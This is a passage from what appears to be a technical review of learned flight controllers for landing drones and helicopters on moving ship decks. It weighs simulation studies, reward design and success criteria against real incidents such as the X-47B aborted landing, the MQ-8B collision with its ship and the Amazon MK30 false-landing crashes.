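The first version of the study covered only the wait. After a reviewer asked how the method would cope with the riskier descent and touchdown, Chang and Ai added two landing scenes, one with more demanding deck motion. The corrected controller finished within the Desired limits for position, speed and tilt in 90.0% of trials in both scenes, the highest rate of the five controllers they compared. Two of the others were more advanced conventional methods that another reviewer had asked for. The corrected controller kept 98.3% of trials within the Adequate limits.

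The same reviewer accepted the wind and deck models for a preliminary study but wrote that "they do not support broad operational claims". The deck moved as a sum of sine waves, which is more regular than a real ship's motion in a random sea. The ground effect formula assumes a level, stationary surface and air that adjusts instantly, so it cannot represent the delayed changes in flow caused by a deck that rises and tilts. A third reviewer asked whether simulation alone was reliable enough.

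Chang and Ai agreed with most of this. They called the work a feasibility study, added confidence intervals and statistical tests, and listed better models of the airwake, ground effect and touchdown as future work. The reviewer who had raised the modelling objections then recommended acceptance. The revision rightly narrowed the claims but left the wind model unchanged. The 90% landing rate therefore applies to a helicopter in CETI turbulence, and the helicopter's performance behind a real hangar is still unknown.

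### A safety constraint and training against gusts

A safety requirement can also be part of training. In *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling*, Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra trained a correction to guide a helicopter's refuelling probe into a basket towed by a tanker. The helicopter had to avoid overshooting with a probability of at least 0.99 over seven seconds. The training algorithm gave an extra reward for each step spent in the safe region, and increased that reward whenever the controller spent too little time there.

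The learned correction met the safety requirement in every run on the simplified helicopter model used for training, which tilts instantly on command, but violated this requirement on a full helicopter model. Each row below comes from 100 simulated dockings on the full model.

| Controller | Mean docking error | Largest docking error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.324 m | 0.551 m |
| With learned correction | 0.246 m | 1.334 m |
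| With learned correction and safety constraint | 0.307 m | 1.140 m |

Both learned corrections reduced the average error but more than doubled the largest error, which would matter more than the average beside a hangar. The guarantee of 0.99 also held only for the model used in training, so a similar guarantee obtained in a simplified airwake would provide little assurance in a real airwake.

Saj, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Vision-based Ship Landing of UAVs*, instead varied the wind during training. They trained their policy in steady winds of up to 10 metres per second, sudden changes of up to 5 metres per second, and winds that rose and fell over 10 to 50 seconds. The policy can detect the wind's effect from the drone's recent positions and speeds, which it receives as input, and it controls only roll and pitch. In simulation, a sudden 5-metre-per-second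 crosswind pushed the drone a third as far off position as it did under a conventional controller. The drone returned to position in under two seconds, compared with at least 15 under the conventional controller.

The team then flew a small quadrotor onto a model ship platform, with a fan blowing at up to 5 metres per second, and report safe landings in every wind arrangement tested. This is useful evidence that the policy works outside the simulator. But the main energy of a ship's airwake begins at 0.2 cycles per second, and the slow wind cycles in training were all below that, with only the sudden changes in wind containing anything faster.

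A separate command handles the vertical descent and does not respond to the deck's motion. Saj and colleagues chose this because Navy pilots do the same, and because following it can destabilise the aircraft. With this design, the policy cannot correct a loss of lift or avoid a rising deck, so the safety argument would have to cover both separately.

### Wind limits for a particular ship

A hazard analysis needs a stated range of wind speeds for each wind direction over a particular ship's deck. Dadswell and colleagues explain that the pilot's workload usually sets the limit in winds from ahead, tail rotor control sets it in winds from the side, and engine power often sets it in winds from behind. British rules require at least 10% of yaw control to remain in reserve in steady flight, and 5% during brief corrections. A drone needs equivalent reserves for its own motors and controls. Chang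 and Ai's three wind directions run from the bow to one side and include none from astern.

Results from one ship do not transfer easily to another. In simulated landings on ships of the same shape but different lengths, Scott and colleagues found that the 100-metre ship was the hardest to land on, because of its deck motion. The 200-metre ship was the next hardest, because of its airwake, and the 150-metre ship was the easiest.

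The analysis also needs a bound on how far a gust can move the aircraft, since that determines how close to the hangar it can safely wait. *Control Equivalent Turbulence Input for Inner Loop Controller Performance Evaluation* (2026) uses flight tests of a small unmanned helicopter to estimate such bounds. A learned controller's performance can drop sharply outside the conditions it was trained in, so the most important tests are at the highest permitted wind speed in each direction and slightly above it.

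Sea trials may not provide those winds. Dadswell and colleagues note that if a trial team cannot find a particular wind, the navy does not clear the aircraft to fly in it, even if doing so would have been safe. Simulation could cover the missing winds, but only for directions in which somebody has checked the simulated airwake against measurements. For the Type 23, they had checked it only for a headwind.

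## What trials and accidents of conventionally programmed drones have shown

Simulations of deck motion and ship wind leave out many of the ways a flight can go wrong. In drone flights, a computer has failed during the approach, an aircraft has hit the ship moments after leaving it, and software has stopped the motors in mid-air because it wrongly detected a landing. There was no sign that a learned controller caused any of these failures, but a learned controller would also need protection against them.

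### An aborted carrier landing with an airfield in range

On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an unmanned jet that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, landed on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush off the coast of Virginia. It was the first unmanned aircraft to make an arrested landing on a carrier at sea, using a tailhook to catch a wire stretched across the deck. The jet flew for 35 minutes from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, caught the third wire and slowed from about 145 knots to a stop in under 350 feet, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *X-47B Makes Historic First Arrested Landing at Sea* (2013). The carrier then launched it by catapult, and it landed again, catching the second wire, according to Defense Media Network.

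On the third approach that day, one of the X-47B's three navigation computers, which constantly checked one another, failed four miles from the ship. The hook and landing gear were already down (The Aviationist, 2013). According to Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013), the other two computers detected the fault, and the aircraft pulled up by itself and waited for instructions from a human operator. The test team decided against another attempt and sent it to NASA's airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia, which was closer than Patuxent River. It landed there without incident.

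Nothing suggests that machine learning played a part in this. The programme manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, credited the aircraft's "pre-planned logic" in HRANA's *Navy: Glitch In X-47B Test Only Proves Unmanned Aircraft's Reliability*. Having three computers keeps that logic fairly simple, because the one that disagrees with the other two is probably faulty. With only two, a disagreement would not show which was wrong. The same check would expose a broken computer running a learned controller, but it would not catch a bad decision, because three copies of one network that receive the same sensor readings will all issue the same command.

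The fault also appeared early enough for the X-47B to divert. At 145 knots, the aircraft was still about a minute and a half from the carrier, and it had enough fuel to reach land. The Navy had assigned Wallops as its divert site, and NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* notes that the aircraft had never used one before. It flew home four weeks later. Breaking off the landing protected the ship both in this case and in 2012, when the Fire Scout could not lock on to its recovery system off West Africa. The Fire Scout had no runway within reach, so its operators ditched it in the sea.

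The following Monday, a second X-47B abandoned its only approach and also landed safely ashore. Ewing (2013), in *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts*, counts this as the fourth attempt overall. The July trials therefore produced two landings, two aborts and no crashes, so a 50% landing rate and a crash rate of zero would both be accurate summaries.

FlightGlobal reported that the trials had fallen short of the programme's goal of at least three arrested landings. NAVAIR, the Naval Air Systems Command, replied that the objective was to complete a carrier landing, which the programme had done. Stating the required result in writing before the first flight would prevent this kind of dispute, and doing so matters more for a safety case than for a demonstration. The two landings are weak evidence about smaller ships, which move more in the same waves.

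### A helicopter that struck its own ship

On the afternoon of 26 April 2021, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter nearly 32 feet long, took off from the US Navy littoral combat ship USS Charleston and hit the ship's side. According to the U.S. Navy (2021), the collision damaged a safety net and the hull, apparently only above the waterline. The helicopter fell into the sea, and the crew did not recover it. Nobody was hurt, and the Charleston continued to operate.

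The cause of the crash is still unclear. The Associated Press (2021) reported that it was under investigation and that the Navy declined to give further details, and the Navy does not appear to have published any findings since. A mechanical failure, a gust, a software fault or an operator's mistake could each explain a collision just after take-off, and investigators would have had to distinguish between them without the wreckage. The Fire Scout flies on hand-written control laws, so the accident is not evidence against learned controllers, but it shows that a conventionally programmed aircraft already in naval service can hit its own ship.

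A count of failed landings would omit this crash because the helicopter was taking off. But an aircraft that aborts a landing flies much as it would on takeoff, climbing away from the deck at low speed in disturbed air, close to the hangar and the deck edge. An abort is often the safest choice, but it can still be dangerous, so trials should include aborts from every height at which the controller may order one, each starting in the worst wind that the operating limits allow.

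Close to a ship, there may be very little time to correct an error. A hovering helicopter that tilts 10° towards the hangar covers 10 metres in about 3.4 seconds if nothing corrects it. In that time, a remote operator would have to notice the drift, decide what to do and send a command over a data link that adds delay. The X-47B's operator could take over after the aircraft had climbed away, but beside the hangar the automatic system has to make the first correction itself.

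The British defence standard would not count this collision as an accident because nobody was hurt, so a safety case has to cover damage to the ship separately. Navies usually rig safety nets around the edge of a flight deck to catch people who fall. If this net was one of those, the helicopter came down right beside a place where the crew work, and with slightly different timing or position it might have hit someone. It is much better for a failing aircraft to come down in the sea next to the ship, and a safety case should explain how the aircraft gets there if it can no longer land.

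### Two drones that shut down in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 has six propellers for vertical flight and cruises like an aeroplane. Shortly before 10 a.m., one MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to its landing pad and began to descend. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to its propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). These details come from Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which reprints a Bloomberg report based partly on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

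RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's official entry, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The bad indication led to the loss of power. The entry lists substantial damage, no injuries, and daylight with weather good enough for visual flight, and it does not mention lidar or rain.

The MK30 measured its height with lidar, which finds distance by timing reflected laser pulses. According to Bloomberg's account, reprinted in Claims Journal, the software update had made the lidar sensors more prone to error in rain. They gave readings consistent with a drone on the ground, so the software registered a landing and shut the propellers down. DroneDJ (2025) likewise traces the crashes to a change that made the lidar more sensitive.

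Sources disagree about the role of rain. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and attributed the rain explanation to the NTSB. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* later reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. A light shower over the range might have missed the nearest weather station, but this is a guess. The sources agree on a software update, a false height reading and a loss of power, which are enough to establish the hazard. If rain did contribute, tests in dry weather would not have revealed the fault, which matters for ships because their sensors are constantly exposed to rain and spray.

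No source describes the landing logic as learned. The MK30 also has a perception system that searches for clear places to land. That system may well use trained networks, but nobody has linked it to these crashes.

#### Would a second kind of sensor have helped?

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, also detected landings with two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushed in when the drone touched down. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. The engineers left the switches off the MK30. Amazon did not explain why, but companies often remove parts to save weight and cost. The MK27's designers had also wanted it to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

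Amazon called the report misleading. Spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was irresponsible to assume a different system would have prevented a past accident. Kudrna also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the switches, that the MK30 was safer than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed the design.

Bloomberg's sources have the stronger argument on the narrow question of the switches, because under a two-of-three rule, two working switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading at 217 feet. Amazon is right that this does not make the older drone safer overall, since it could have failed in other ways. But if the MK30 had a replacement for the switches on the day of the crashes, that replacement did not keep the propellers running.

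The choice of rule matters in both directions, because software can also miss a real landing. Suppose that each of three sensors wrongly indicates a landing on one flight in a thousand, and misses a real landing just as often. If their errors are independent, the chances are:

| Rule for accepting a landing | False landing | Missed landing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough, and there is only one | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
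| Any two of three sensors agree | about 3 in a million | about 3 in a million |
| All three sensors agree | 1 in a billion | about 3 in 1,000 |

Requiring all three sensors to detect contact before the drone registers a landing nearly eliminates false detections but triples the risk of missing a real landing. A missed landing is a nuisance on a runway but dangerous on a rolling deck because the motors keep running. Requiring only two of the three sensors is a compromise, but it can register a landing too early on a tilted deck. One leg touches first, and its switch and the lidar are then enough to register a landing while the other leg is still in the air.

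The figures in the table also hold only if the errors are independent. Three identical lidars running the same software in the same rain could all be wrong at once. A lidar and a mechanical switch are less likely to share a fault, so a mix of sensor types is more useful than extra copies of one.

Software could also reject readings that make no physical sense. If the measured height fell from 66 metres to zero within a twentieth of a second, the drone would have had to descend at 1,320 metres per second, so the reading must be wrong. This test works over flat ground, but at sea a correct reading also jumps when an aircraft crosses from the water to a deck several metres above it. The software would have to accept that jump and still reject false ones.

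#### Why a false landing can be worse than a hard one

Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses all thrust at 66 metres hits the ground after about 3.7 seconds at roughly 36 metres per second. Even from 15 feet, the height of the MQ-8C Fire Scout's low hover, a multirotor drone that shut down would hit the deck at about 9.5 metres per second, with more than sixty times the impact energy of a hard landing at 1.2 metres per second.

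A false landing signal also disables the abort, because the software treats the descent as finished. A backup that relies on the same height reading would fail in the same way. Any system that can cut thrust above a heaving deck therefore needs independent evidence that the deck is there. This includes systems that deliberately cut thrust just above the surface, as Shankar and colleagues' did.

The two MK30 crashes came four minutes apart, so they almost certainly shared a cause. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to "a systemic problem". A learned controller copied to every drone in a fleet raises the same concern. If the first drone crashes while landing, an operator on land can ground the rest, but a ship's crew with a second drone already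 in the air still has to land it somewhere.

Amazon suspended deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the software. UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test Crash* quotes the company as saying that the crashes were not the "primary reason". Amazon had also found that dust around its Phoenix site could in rare cases cause inaccurate height readings. On 12 March, the Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes, including some to height sensing. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident. It declined to explain how they work, so outsiders cannot judge whether the inputs are independent.

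### A landing at sea without GPS

On 14 October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had landed on a pitching vessel at sea without GPS or pilot control. The Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division developed the software, and its full statement appears in Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). The drone used onboard commercial-standard cameras, motion sensors and electronics, and navigated to the ship by recognising its shape and other visual cues. The guidance software predicted the deck's rise and fall in real time so that the drone could touch down smoothly. Before the sea trials, engineers tested it indoors over a scale model of a Yard Patrol craft, a small Navy vessel.

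Landing by camera could remove the dependence on separate landing equipment. The Fire Scout off West Africa could not land without a lock on its recovery system, which the Naval Air Systems Command identifies as the UAS Common Automated Recovery System. The Navy says traditional landing systems also rely on radar that costs millions of dollars and on ship modifications that can take months. A drone that finds the deck with its own camera needs none of this, but it does need a clear view of the ship. The Navy did not say whether it had flown the drone at night, in fog or with spray on the lens.

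The announcement leaves out most of what a safety case would need:

- **Landings.** The Navy gave no number, so the trial could have included two landings or two hundred.
- **Conditions.** It described the vessel as pitching but gave no sea state, wind speed or measurement of the deck's motion.
- **Failures.** It did not mention any crashes, aborts or timeouts, and did not say that there were none.
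- **Touchdown.** It gave no contact speeds and no limits for an acceptable landing.
- **Learning.** It did not say whether any part of the system was trained.

Naval Today's *US Navy drone lands autonomously on moving ship without GPS* (2026) repeated the announcement two days later without giving any of this information. Software that recognises ships in camera images often uses a trained neural network, so the vision system may be learned even if the flight controller is not. Until the Navy says whether the flight controller was learned, this landing does not count as evidence for either learned or conventional control.

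The demonstration still matters because the drone landed on a real vessel at sea, which neither of the two learned controllers tested in 2026 has done. It does not support everything in the Navy's announcement, which said the software can scale from small quadcopters to large combat aircraft and is ready for operational testing on fleet platforms. The flights used what the Navy called a tactical drone. A large aircraft responds more slowly to commands, is affected differently by the airwake and does far more damage if it hits the ship, so each new type would need its own trials.

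Peter Arslanian, an engineer on the project, presented the system as a way to give drones new abilities "with a simple software upgrade", an advantage for a navy short of deck space and money. The MK30 crashes followed a software update, so an upgrade that is simple to install, including a retrained controller, may still need extensive testing.

The Navy designed the system for places where an enemy is jamming satellites and communications, which are also the conditions in which an abort is hardest to complete. In 2013 a human operator chose an airfield for the X-47B after it pulled up. A drone whose communications are jammed would have to choose for itself, then reach another ship or an airfield without GPS. The MK30 can respond to trouble over land by scanning for clear ground and landing there, but the alternatives at sea are another deck, a distant runway or the water. The Navy did not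 say what its drone would do if it could not land.

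## A learned landing tested 411 times on a moving pad and in a wave pool

Angelis and colleagues, from the Technical University of Denmark and the University of Zurich, used a learned flight controller to land a small quadrotor by camera. The drone touched down within their published landing limits in 257 of 411 physical trials (63%) and stayed on the pad in 399 (97%). The US Navy did not say how often its own camera-guided drone landed.

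### From two camera images to a thrust command

The controller issues a new command about 30 times a second, in five steps:

1. A camera under the drone takes a picture, and a detector finds the part that shows the landing pad.
2. Standard software, either A-KAZE or SURF, picks the 25 most distinctive points in the pattern on the pad. It records each point's position in the image and a descriptor, a list of 64 numbers that serves as a fingerprint.
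3. A neural network called an encoder compares these points with those from the previous picture, using the descriptors to match them up. The way the points have shifted between the pictures carries information about how the pad is moving relative to the drone.
4. The policy, a second network, receives the encoder's output, the drone's velocity, orientation and rate of rotation at both moments, and the previous command.
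5. The policy outputs roll, pitch, yaw and total thrust, and the autopilot carries them out.

The whole process takes 39 milliseconds with SURF and 53 with A-KAZE.

The networks were trained on simulated points, not photographs. The simulator scattered 25 points over a virtual pad, gave each a random descriptor, dropped a fifth of the descriptors at every step and added noise to the rest. The networks therefore use descriptors only to match points between pictures, which let the team switch between A-KAZE and SURF on the real drone without retraining.

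No step in the system calculates the pad's position, tilt or speed. Angelis and colleagues tested how much of this information the networks held anyway by training a small separate network, called a probe, to estimate it from their internal values. For the version flown in the physical trials, the probe estimated the pad's relative velocity with a typical error of 0.12 metres per second, but its tilt estimates were wrong by 7.3° on average. That error is large compared with the 10° landing limit, and the team connects it with the tilt failures in their flights.

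This design makes a runtime safety filter harder to add. Binet and Kalra's programmed system measures the deck's motion explicitly, so a filter could check the same numbers. A filter for the learned policy would need its own estimate of the deck's motion. The policy also has very little information for deciding whether to wait, because two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart show how the pad is moving now but not whether a calm spell is coming.

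### What counted as a landing

In training and simulation, a landing succeeded if the drone met four conditions at the same moment:

- It was less than 1 metre from the pad horizontally.
- Its vertical position error was less than 0.2 metres.
- Its orientation was within 10° of the pad's.
- Its velocity differed from the pad's by less than 1.5 metres per second, counting all directions together.

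An attempt failed if the drone strayed more than 10 metres away or hit the pad with a force of more than 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram. An attempt that ran out of time without failing in either way counted as a timeout.

None of the four conditions requires contact. A drone 15 centimetres above the pad and closing at 1.4 metres per second counts as landed, so the simulation can end before a bounce. An object dropped from 11 centimetres hits the ground at about 1.5 metres per second. A small quadrotor may well survive an impact at that speed, but a heavier aircraft would need its own limit.

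Tilt is also judged relative to the pad, so a drone that lines up perfectly with a pad tilted at 25° succeeds, even though it is then sitting on a 25° slope. The landing limit on Oliver Hazard Perry frigates is 8° of roll, so a ship would need a separate limit on the deck's own tilt.

### A bonus that shrinks with time

The reward for a successful landing depends on how much time is left. Its two terms combine into

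landing bonus = B × (1 − t ÷ T)

where t is the time taken, T is the time limit and B is the full bonus. A landing a quarter of the way through the allowed time earns 75% of the bonus, and one at the last moment earns almost nothing. Angelis and colleagues did this to stop the drone from hovering near the pad. The concern is reasonable, because the drone also earns a little at every step for keeping the pad in view and matching its motion, so hovering could otherwise pay well.

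Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of γ = 0.98 per step. If the simulator ran at 30 decisions a second, as the real drone did, a reward five seconds away counts for 5% of its value.

Suppose the drone has ten seconds left and can descend now or wait two seconds for a better moment. Waiting cuts the bonus to 80%, and discounting cuts it to 30% of that, leaving 24%. On the bonus alone, a certain landing in two seconds is worth no more than a 24% chance of landing now. The penalty for failing and the small rewards for hovering both favour waiting, so the trained policy should hurry less than this comparison implies, but the reward still strongly favours landing early.

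The physical flights are consistent with this explanation. The motion rig rolled 20° to each side every five seconds, so it was within 10° of level for 0.8 seconds at a time, with gaps of 1.7 seconds. Waiting for the next level spell would therefore have delayed a landing only briefly. The policy landed in 3.5 to 5 seconds on average, and excessive tilt was by far its most common fault. The reward may not be the cause, since the policy also had poor information about tilt. Retraining it with a bonus that does not shrink would help distinguish the two explanations.

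The policy has no clock either, so it cannot wait early on and hurry later. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem using PPO, the same algorithm Angelis and colleagues used. They simulated a car stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. At each step the car could stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving up a place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision. A policy that could see the time remaining learned when the risk was worth taking. Without a clock, training produced different poor strategies depending on the random starting point.

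Other landing studies treat time differently. WaveLander, by Li and colleagues, deducts a small fixed amount for each step before touchdown. The forecast-based planner from Li and colleagues at Shanghai University earns 5,000 points for a landing at any time and loses 2,000 for any other ending. A timeout therefore loses as many points as a crash, so a drone that received the remaining time as an input would lose nothing extra by attempting a reckless descent when time was nearly up. Angelis and colleagues penalise only failures, which is safer in this respect. Waiting matters at sea because it uses fuel, and a policy could account for that properly only if it received the remaining fuel as an input.

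### 500 simulated landings per method

The team compared two versions of the learned controller with an existing programmed method, MPC-NE, in 500 simulated landings per method. The fixed-pattern version was trained on one regular grid of points and uses a printed marker to locate them. The random-pattern version can use any surface with enough detail. The simulated pad tilted up to 30° and moved vertically by up to 5 metres, following a sum of five sine waves.

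| Method | Success | Crash or timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, fixed pattern | 74.21% | 25.79% |
| Learned, random pattern | 63.08% | 36.92% |
| MPC-NE | 48.60% | 51.40% |

The fixed-pattern version also had the lowest crash rate. The paper reports success and crash rates but not timeout rates, so readers have to infer timeouts by subtracting the other two from 100%. If the crash figures follow the failure rule used in training, they may also include drones that strayed too far but hit nothing.

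The split matters especially for MPC-NE because this method is designed to wait. *Landing a UAV in harsh winds and turbulent open waters* (Gupta, Pairet and colleagues, 2022) describes how it breaks the deck's roll and pitch into sine waves, predicts them about a second ahead, and holds the drone above the deck until the deck is about to be nearly level. Under a time limit, this waiting can end in a timeout, which at sea might just mean another approach.

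The comparison also put MPC-NE at a disadvantage because its designers, Gupta and colleagues, assumed that the boat would barely move up and down, whereas here it moved vertically by up to 5 metres. In their own simulation, where the deck also tilted up to 30°, they counted any landing at less than 20° of tilt as a success and reported only three failures. The learned controllers did better in Angelis and colleagues' test, but this does not establish that they would do better on a large ship with little heave, which MPC-NE was built for.

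Of the two learned versions, the random-pattern one was faster on average but succeeded 11 percentage points less often. The fixed-pattern policies made more corrections close to the pad. A marker is easy to paint on a ship's deck, and the higher success rate would usually justify the extra seconds.

### Why five training runs may not be enough

Reinforcement learning uses random starting weights and random practice flights. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so training again with another seed produces a different policy. Angelis and colleagues trained five policies for each learned version, and the table shows the average success rate of the five. MPC-NE involves no such training, so it has a single result.

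Averages over training runs can hide the bad ones. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of runs failed, and the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not cover the failed runs' scores. If 30% of seeds produce a bad policy, a sample of five seeds has a 17% chance of including none of them, and if 10% do, the chance is 59%.

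Five seeds also give only a rough average. In the benchmark study *CRAX* (2026), the 95% confidence interval extended 40% on either side of the mean score with three seeds and 22% with five. These figures come from other tasks, and landing results may vary less between seeds.

A ship would carry one policy, so its crew need to know how that policy performs. A developer can train several policies and keep the best. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes doing this for a robot that inserts pegs into holes. Some of its policies had learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it again, which worked in simulation but often failed on the real robot. The team therefore added noise to the commands in simulation, kept the policy that performed best, and found that this test predicted real performance well. A similar test could work for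 landing, but the chosen policy's score on it will tend to overstate how well that policy performs, so the safety evidence has to come from new trials.

### How 58% becomes 97%

The physical trials used the random-pattern version. The team flew one trained policy with both feature extractors on the motion rig. They then tested the same system, without retraining, on a float in a pool where people made waves by hand. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

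| Test | Flights | Within touchdown limits | Stayed on the pad | Too much tilt | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rig, SURF | 181 | 104 (57.5%) | 174 (96.1%) | 75 | 9 |
| Rig, A-KAZE | 177 | 105 (59.3%) | 173 (97.7%) | 70 | 6 |
| Pool | 53 | 48 (90.6%) | 52 (98.1%) | 2 | 4 |

A landing is a "touchdown success" if it stays within the limits used in the simulation. "General success" also counts landings that broke a limit, as long as the drone remained on the pad without bouncing off or crashing. Including these landings raises the success rate on the rig from 58% to 97% and reclassifies 142 failures as successes across all three tests.

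On the rig, the learned policy exceeded the 10° tilt limit about 40% of the time. A drone that stayed level and landed at a random moment would have exceeded it two-thirds of the time, because the pad was tilted by more than 10° for two-thirds of each cycle. The policy was therefore adjusting to the tilt or timing its landings to some extent, but not reliably.

Both measures of success are useful. Stephenson and Greeff (2026) explain in *Impact-Aware Model Predictive Control for UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform* that relative vertical motion can make a drone rebound. Checking whether the drone stays down can catch rebounds that the touchdown limits miss. But staying down also depends on the aircraft and the surface. If both land 15° out of line, a light quadrotor may settle harmlessly, while a 100 kg helicopter could strike the deck with its rotor. The paper reporting the 411 tests does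 not state how long the drone had to remain on the pad.

If a navy required a 95% success rate, the rig flights would pass if success meant only staying on the pad, but fail badly if the touchdown limits applied. Anyone who defines success after seeing the results can therefore decide whether the aircraft passes. Before the first flight, a safety claim should specify both the contact limits and how long the aircraft must stay in place, based on what its landing gear can withstand and on the danger to the crew.

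Angelis and colleagues did well to publish both figures. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticises the common habit of reporting a success rate with little information about the criteria or the failures. However, Angelis and colleagues do not say how many of the 12 flights in which the drone did not stay on the pad were crashes, rebounds or timeouts. If tilt and speed account for all the missed landings, then 7, 4 and 1 flights in the three tests broke both limits, which exactly matches the number in each test that did not stay on the pad. A drone that is both badly tilted and too fast may get thrown off, or the team may have recorded any flight that ended badly as breaking both limits.

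### How rough the physical tests were

The simulated motion was meant to reflect a "Very Rough" sea, with waves of 4 to 6 metres. The physical tests were much gentler, especially in heave.

| | Simulation | Motion rig | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | up to 30° in roll and pitch | 20° of roll to each side | 25° of roll and 23° of pitch, peak to peak |
| Vertical motion | up to 5 m | 0.25 m up and down from the middle | 13 cm peak to peak |
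| Typical period | mixed | 5 s | 1.0–1.2 s |
| Wind | none described | none described | none described |

Even if the 5 metres in the simulation is the full distance from bottom to top, it is ten times the rig's travel and nearly forty times the pool's. A deck that heaves 2.5 metres above and below its average height every ten seconds reaches about 1.6 metres per second, which is over the landing limit before the drone adds any speed. The rig and the float both peaked at roughly 0.3 metres per second, so a drone could descend onto either at 1 metre per second, at any moment, and stay within the limit. The physical trials therefore barely tested whether the policy can cope with heave.

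The pool tested irregular motion, which was not part of the policy's training. In its larger swings the float rolled at up to about 50° per second, around ten times as fast as a frigate rolling to its 8° limit. But if the float's roll and pitch followed the usual bell curve for waves, it was tilted by more than 10° only about 3% of the time. A drone that stayed level and landed at random moments would have broken the tilt limit about that often, and the learned policy broke it in 2 of 53 flights, or 4%. The 91% success rate in the pool is therefore mostly due to the smaller tilt, and it is imprecise because it comes from only 53 flights.

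The team probably flew the pool trials indoors. The Technical University of Denmark owns DTU ASTA, an air dome with a 6.5-by-3.5-metre pool and, inside, the satellite navigation signal the drone would have needed. DTU ASTA's *list of facilities, equipment and prices* (2026) includes a device for making a current in the pool but no wind machine. If the trials took place there, the moving air came mainly from the drone's own propellers. Gupta and colleagues used MPC-NE, which lost in the simulation, to land a drone outdoors on a boat rocking 17° to each side in a wind of 7 metres per second, with less than 5° of tilt at touchdown. They do not say how many landings they made.

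Researchers can test landings on more realistic deck motion without going to sea. *Vision-based Quadrotor Landing Tests on a Large Stochastic Platform under Degraded Visibility* (2026) describes landings on a 1.5-ton motion platform that reproduces the irregular movement of a US Navy destroyer. The tests also included partly covered deck markings, dimmed lights, glare and water distortion, and the drone landed in every scenario.

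## Fifty-one landings on a heaving deck with a runtime safety filter

At the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, Shankar and colleagues built their experiment around heave, the up-and-down motion that was nearly absent from the motion rig and pool float Angelis and colleagues used. The Kanpur deck moved up and down over 70 centimetres, and a learned controller landed a 3.2 kg quadrotor on it in all 51 trials. A runtime safety filter checked every descent and aborted 30 of them.

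### Training with six seconds of the future

The policy receives 17 numbers, 20 times a second. They give the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the deck, the direction of gravity, and the previous command. They include no forecast of the deck's motion. The network is recurrent, which means it carries a memory from one step to the next, so it can use recent readings to estimate where the deck is in its swing. Versions without a memory did not learn to land.

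Training also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. If a command turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes that command more likely. The critic is used only in training, so it can use information that no aircraft has. Shankar and colleagues gave it the next six seconds of deck height, which are available in the simulator because it replays heave records from the SCONE library.

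A critic that has only the present readings cannot easily distinguish a well-timed descent from a lucky one. Given the next six seconds of deck motion, it can evaluate each command against that motion, which gives the policy clearer feedback on its timing. In flight, the policy has no forecast and relies on what it learned to associate with recent deck motion. Li and colleagues trained WaveLander without any future deck motion, on a simulated drone that could move only vertically.

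Shankar and colleagues trained on four half-hour heave records and kept a fifth for validation and testing. The reward included a bonus for touching down within 20 centimetres of the centre at no more than 0.25 metres per second. A penalty, based on the same calculation as the safety filter, applied to descending too fast to slow down in time.

### Five controllers in simulation

The team compared five controllers over about 10,500 simulated touchdowns each.

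| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | median touchdown speed 0.044 m/s |
| Learned, without the stopping penalty | median 0.077 m/s |
| Learned, without the penalty or the future deck height | no better than the programmed controller |
| Programmed controller that tracks the deck and descends straight | usually within 0.25 m/s, but landed gently half as often as the full method |
| Constant descent at 0.25 m/s | over 0.25 m/s in 41% of landings |

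This comparison is useful because it separates the effects of two training choices. Without the future deck height, the learned policy had no advantage over a fairly simple programmed controller, so learning alone does not explain the gain. Unlike the Dutch strategy for an unmanned helicopter, none of the five controllers used an explicit forecast in flight, so the comparison does not show that learning beats good conventional timing. It also covers only touchdown speed, not how often each controller missed the deck or ran out of time.

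On the real rig, the drone cut its thrust just above the deck while closing at 0.27 to 0.29 metres per second on average, about six times the simulated median.

### How much room the drone needs to slow down

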